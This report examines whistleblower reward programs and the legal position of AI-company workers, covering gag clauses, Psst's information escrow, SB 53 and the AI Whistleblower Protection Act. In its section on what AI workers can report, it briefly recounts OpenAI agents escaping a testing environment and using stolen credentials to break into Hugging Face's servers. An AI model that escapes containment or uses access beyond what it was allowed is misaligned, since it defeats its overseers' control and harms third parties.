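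The quality of tips is harder to measure. Schneier and Sanders wrote that the extra tips had not increased enforcement actions, and that many gave the agency little to act on. A year earlier, WhistleblowersUK had written that the US agencies had reported no evidence of frivolous or malicious filings, and that lawyers paid by results have good reason to turn away weak cases. But anyone willing to give their name can send the SEC a tip without a lawyer, so lawyers don't screen every tip. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC complained of frivolous claims for awards in its fiscal 2025 report to Congress. People file those claims to ask for a share after a case has succeeded, so the claims waste staff time but don't show that the original tips were bad.

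*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of whether rewards lead insiders to report fraud. The three economists examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. They compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits, with other industries, where they usually cannot. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap is large and in the direction Inman would predict, but the two groups of companies differ in more than rewards. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light, so it is little help in counting the bad tips that came with them.

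The evidence on internal reporting mostly favors Inman's side. According to WhistleblowersUK, more than 75 percent of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company. The group also cites a 2013 survey in which only 3 percent of whistleblowers went directly to the government. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello found the same pattern in a 2010 study for the New England Journal of Medicine, for which they interviewed 26 whistleblowers from successful fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Many also described strained relationships and stress-related illness, although they had won.

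Both the SEC figure and the interviews leave out people whose cases failed, who may have behaved differently. A program's rules also affect whom employees tell first. A Justice Department program begun in 2024 pays only for information the department doesn't already have, and Debevoise warns that this gives employees a reason to report there before telling their company.

WhistleblowersUK says the CFTC program cost less than $21 million to run over ten years and recovered more than $2.6 billion. That answers the regulators' complaint about expensive administration, at least for an agency that imposes large fines. But the $21 million excludes the awards themselves, which exceeded $330 million by 2023, and the cost of the investigators and lawyers who turned tips into cases. Schneier and Sanders pointed out that the SEC's staff had shrunk slightly while tips rose above 50 a day. An agency in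 that position may have to ignore some good tips.

### Britain starts paying as SEC awards fall

British officials have moved toward Inman's position. Ephgrave proposed rewards on the American scale, and the FCA said it was discussing them with the government, according to Law360's *Whistleblower Rewards May Soon Materialize In UK*. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), acted first. In November 2025 it opened the Strengthened Reward Scheme, with awards of up to 30 percent of the tax it collects. HMRC's existing, little-known scheme reportedly paid out £509,000 in 2023, according to the law firm Ashurst. At the maximum rate, the new scheme could award about that much for a single recovery of £1.7 million.

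Inman told the Financial Times that "well-placed, financially motivated whistleblowers and their lawyers will be force multipliers" against tax fraud, according to Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman Quoted in the Financial Times*. She still called the payments a safety net, but she now openly relied on the profit motive, which she had played down in 2018. Tax is probably the easiest place for Britain to test her argument, because a successful tax tip normally brings in money. The FCA would find it harder to copy the scheme if most of its tips still lead to closer supervision and no fine.

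In the United States, SEC awards fell from nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023 to about $60 million in fiscal 2025. The 2023 total was unusually high because it included a single award of $279 million, but even without that award the drop is about 80 percent. Debevoise suggests closer scrutiny of award claims as one explanation, and also describes a general reduction in enforcement under the current administration. The law still entitles a successful whistleblower to at least 10 percent of what the SEC collects, but the agency can bring fewer cases or reject more claims. Because cases take years, some of the people affected will have reported when the SEC was paying far more.

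## The turn to AI companies and her case for their whistleblowers

Inman's new firm began writing about AI within about two months of opening. In May 2024 her partners Hallie Noecker and Max Voldman asked in Newsweek whether AI might one day find enough fraud to become a whistleblower itself, according to Whistleblower Partners' *AI* (2024). In June another partner, Poppy Alexander, warned in The Hill that AI companies taking government contracts must obey the False Claims Act, an argument the firm summarized in *AI Companies, Meet the False Claims Act* (2024). A year later Eric Havian and Ari Yampolsky told the Daily Journal they were interested in technology companies' defense work. On the day of their interview, Meta and the defense contractor Anduril announced a joint bid for an army contract worth up to $100 million. Havian called companies like Meta "edgy," which he considered a bad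 trait in a federal contractor.

All of this work extends the firm's existing business to new defendants, because an AI company that overcharges the army is in the same legal position as any other supplier that does.

Inman came to AI whistleblowing through technology workers. While she was at Constantine Cannon, Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* listed her among the lawyers behind a guide for employees thinking of speaking up. In March 2024, the month her new firm opened, she published an essay in Newsweek with Amber Scorah and Jennifer Gibson. Scorah had helped run Lioness, which helps insiders publish their stories, and Gibson was a lawyer at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. That September, Scorah, Gibson and Rebecca Petras founded Psst. Inman and her client Mark MacGann joined the founding board, and she was its chair by February 2026, when Psst (2026)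 announced Gibson's appointment as executive director.

No public record shows Inman representing an employee of an AI lab, though she could have such clients without outsiders knowing, since the SEC keeps tips confidential. Another firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, sent the SEC the best-known whistleblower complaint about an AI lab, a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. Inman's public comments about AI workers draw mainly on her experience with whistleblowers in other industries.

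### Why AI workers keep quiet

Inman described the position of these workers in a February 2026 interview with Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. She pointed to secret arbitration, which replaces a lawsuit with a private hearing. A worker fired for raising a safety problem may win some money there, but colleagues with the same worry will probably never hear of it. She also said companies were imposing stricter contracts on people who leave and threatening their equity, the shares that can make up much of a technology worker's pay. Immigrants on an employer's visa are even more exposed, because they may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job.

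Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI supports what she said about equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

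The SEC would have to collect $10 million from the company for a 20 percent award to cover the loss of a stake that size. Kokotajlo kept his shares because of publicity, which doesn't help someone who wants to stay anonymous.

### Gag clauses and Rule 21F-17

Inman told Rest of World that companies' gag clauses break Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule against impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or even threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report. It can still forbid an engineer to give a model's code to a competitor, but not to tell the SEC that the company lied to investors about what the model can do. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* warns that companies can break the rule by accident, for example when a manager asks a departing employee to sign away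 every possible claim.

The 2024 complaint asked the SEC to apply this rule to OpenAI. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
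- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up any whistleblower award.

The complaint asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell past and present employees about their right to report. The list of alleged terms comes from the whistleblower's own lawyers, but it closely matches what Inman described two years later.

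The reward laws fit gag clauses better than they fit most problems at AI labs. A contract is easy to copy and hard to explain away, and if the SEC's penalty exceeds $1 million, the person who reported the clause can claim a share. But this depends on the SEC bringing cases, and it now seems less interested in doing so. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), written by its whistleblower office, does not mention Rule 21F-17. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders treat violations that do not involve fraud as less serious. This is indirect evidence, because the officials it quotes were discussing matters such as bookkeeping and internal controls, but a company can also break Rule 21F-17 without defrauding anyone. The rule remains in force, and a worker who has signed a gag clause may still go to the SEC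 even if the agency never penalizes the employer for it.

### Psst's information escrow

Contracts are one obstacle, and another is that few insiders want to be the first to speak. MacGann held back his evidence about Uber for many months while he waited for colleagues to step forward, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), Gibson described three insiders at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. They were working separately, two with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out.

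Psst's remedy is a form of information escrow, which keeps a person's report sealed until someone else files a matching one. Psst opened its "safe," an online deposit box for technology and government workers, in January 2025.

Psst first asks depositors whether they are using a work computer, phone or network. If they are, it tells them how to clear the browser's cache and move to a personal device. They then choose either to speak to a lawyer right away, free of charge and anonymously if they like, or to have Psst do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern. After that, they write their account and pick their industry, employer and subject from menus. Psst's lawyers look for other deposits that match.

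If there is a match and both people consent, Psst puts them in touch. They can then decide, with a lawyer's advice, whether to approach a journalist, a regulator or Congress, or to sue. For example, one engineer might know that a model failed a safety test, and another might know that the sales team told a customer it had passed. Neither can prove much alone, but their combined information may be evidence of fraud.

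Coming forward as a group can also make individual whistleblowers harder to identify. One of Psst's first cases involved former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting AI's ability to cut carbon emissions. Gibson told TIME that because several people came forward, Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information.

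The deposits are less secure than the word "escrow" suggests. A lawyer at Psst holds the key that decrypts them, and an opponent could sue to get it. Legal privilege protects the contents only against people who respect the law. The safe runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than an encrypted messaging app such as Signal. Gibson accepts these weaknesses but considers the existing choices riskier. She wants software to do the matching, so that even she would not see a deposit without a match. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that staff were still doing the matching in August 2025. Psst's *About US* advertises for an engineer to build a version that processes deposits in a protected part of the computer's hardware.

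Waiting has risks. If only one person knows about a danger, no match will ever come and the warning will stay sealed. Delay can also reduce or eliminate a reward. The SEC cut eight awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long, and under the False Claims Act a second person who sues over the same facts is usually too late. The SEC does pay people who report together, though, and one group shared about $12 million that year. Someone with evidence of a fraud should therefore talk to a lawyer before choosing to wait. The sealed option is better suited to people who have only part of the evidence or are not sure that what they saw was wrong.

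### What AI workers can report

In the Rest of World interview, Inman listed things AI workers could report, from AI washing to breaches of sanctions. AI washing means making false or inflated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. The SEC program applies if the claims deceive investors. FinCEN takes tips about sanctions. Fraud in government contracts, which her partners had written about, falls under the False Claims Act.

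Even a clear case may pay a whistleblower nothing. The SEC's first settlements over AI washing, with two investment advisers in March 2024, totaled $400,000, short of the $1 million required for an award.

These programs also cover dangerous AI only indirectly. Suppose a lab tells its investors that it tests every model for help with making biological weapons, and then skips the tests. An employee could report that to the SEC as a false statement, much as Haugen did with Facebook's statements about its products. If another lab skips the tests without ever claiming to run them, its models are just as dangerous, but its employee may have no violation to report. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, describes the same gap in laws against retaliation. Many of them protect only people who report a violation, so they don't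 cover an employee who reports a danger that no law prohibits.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. A reward would have been even less likely, because the employee would have been predicting an accident rather than exposing fraud, and a successful warning would have left no break-in to fine anyone for. British regulators raised this objection to rewards in 2014. It applies more strongly to AI, where the most valuable report may be one that prevents a disaster.

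Inman's argument about rewards therefore covers only some of AI workers' concerns. It applies to lies about AI and to illegal sales. For dangers that are legal, her case has to rest on protection from retaliation and on groups like Psst, which can help people whether or not anyone pays a fine.

### SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

American law gives AI workers only partial protection as whistleblowers. No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, though Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railroads. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report fraud on shareholders or breaches of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

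California's AI law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reveals that a chatbot makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to psychotic episodes. That danger would probably not count as catastrophic. The engineer who built the chatbot might not qualify for protection either, because the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

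The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or catastrophic. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court, which addresses one of Inman's complaints. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

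As the National Whistleblower Center describes it, the bill would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. This wording is flawed because a worker might have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes deleting the phrase.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays rewards. Both compensate workers only for employer retaliation they can prove. Inman criticized British law for the same reason in 2018.

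The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action between the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, and June 2026. By then, 22 groups had written in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill.

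In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices through a confidential website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception, since most states protect only people who report a violation of law.

### A reward for reporting chip smuggling

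Inman's firm, Whistleblower Partners, supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a federal bill that would pay insiders who report violations of US export controls on AI chips. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, particularly to China, and the firm says the bill would close a gap in enforcement. The Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, would run the program and pay awards out of the fines.

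Suppose a sales manager at a computer distributor notices that servers with paperwork listing Malaysia as their destination are being sent on to China. The shipment is illegal, the distributor has money to pay a fine, and the evidence is in private emails and invoices. Inman's argument for rewards is strongest under these conditions. The bill would not help a researcher at an AI lab who thinks a model is unsafe.

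### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On October 9, the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

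The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company told Korbak it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to a letter the three published, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI did not say what information it says they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

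Even if the researchers are right, the existing laws offer them little. Neither side has described a fraud on investors or the government, so the reward programs don't apply. Rule 21F-17 protects contact with the SEC, not with a private nonprofit like METR. SB 53 probably covers safety researchers, but it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. The federal bill would lower the level of danger required, but it too mainly protects reports to the government and an employee's own superiors. Under either measure, the three would have a better claim if they could show they had warned their managers of a serious danger and that OpenAI used the contacts with METR as a pretext. OpenAI denies this in its statement.

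Psst's matching might not have helped them either, since all three worked on safety at the same company. Advice from a lawyer before they shared anything might have helped. Scorah told CJR that many people make mistakes because "they didn't realize they were whistleblowers until it was much too late." A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could easily fail to realize it in time.
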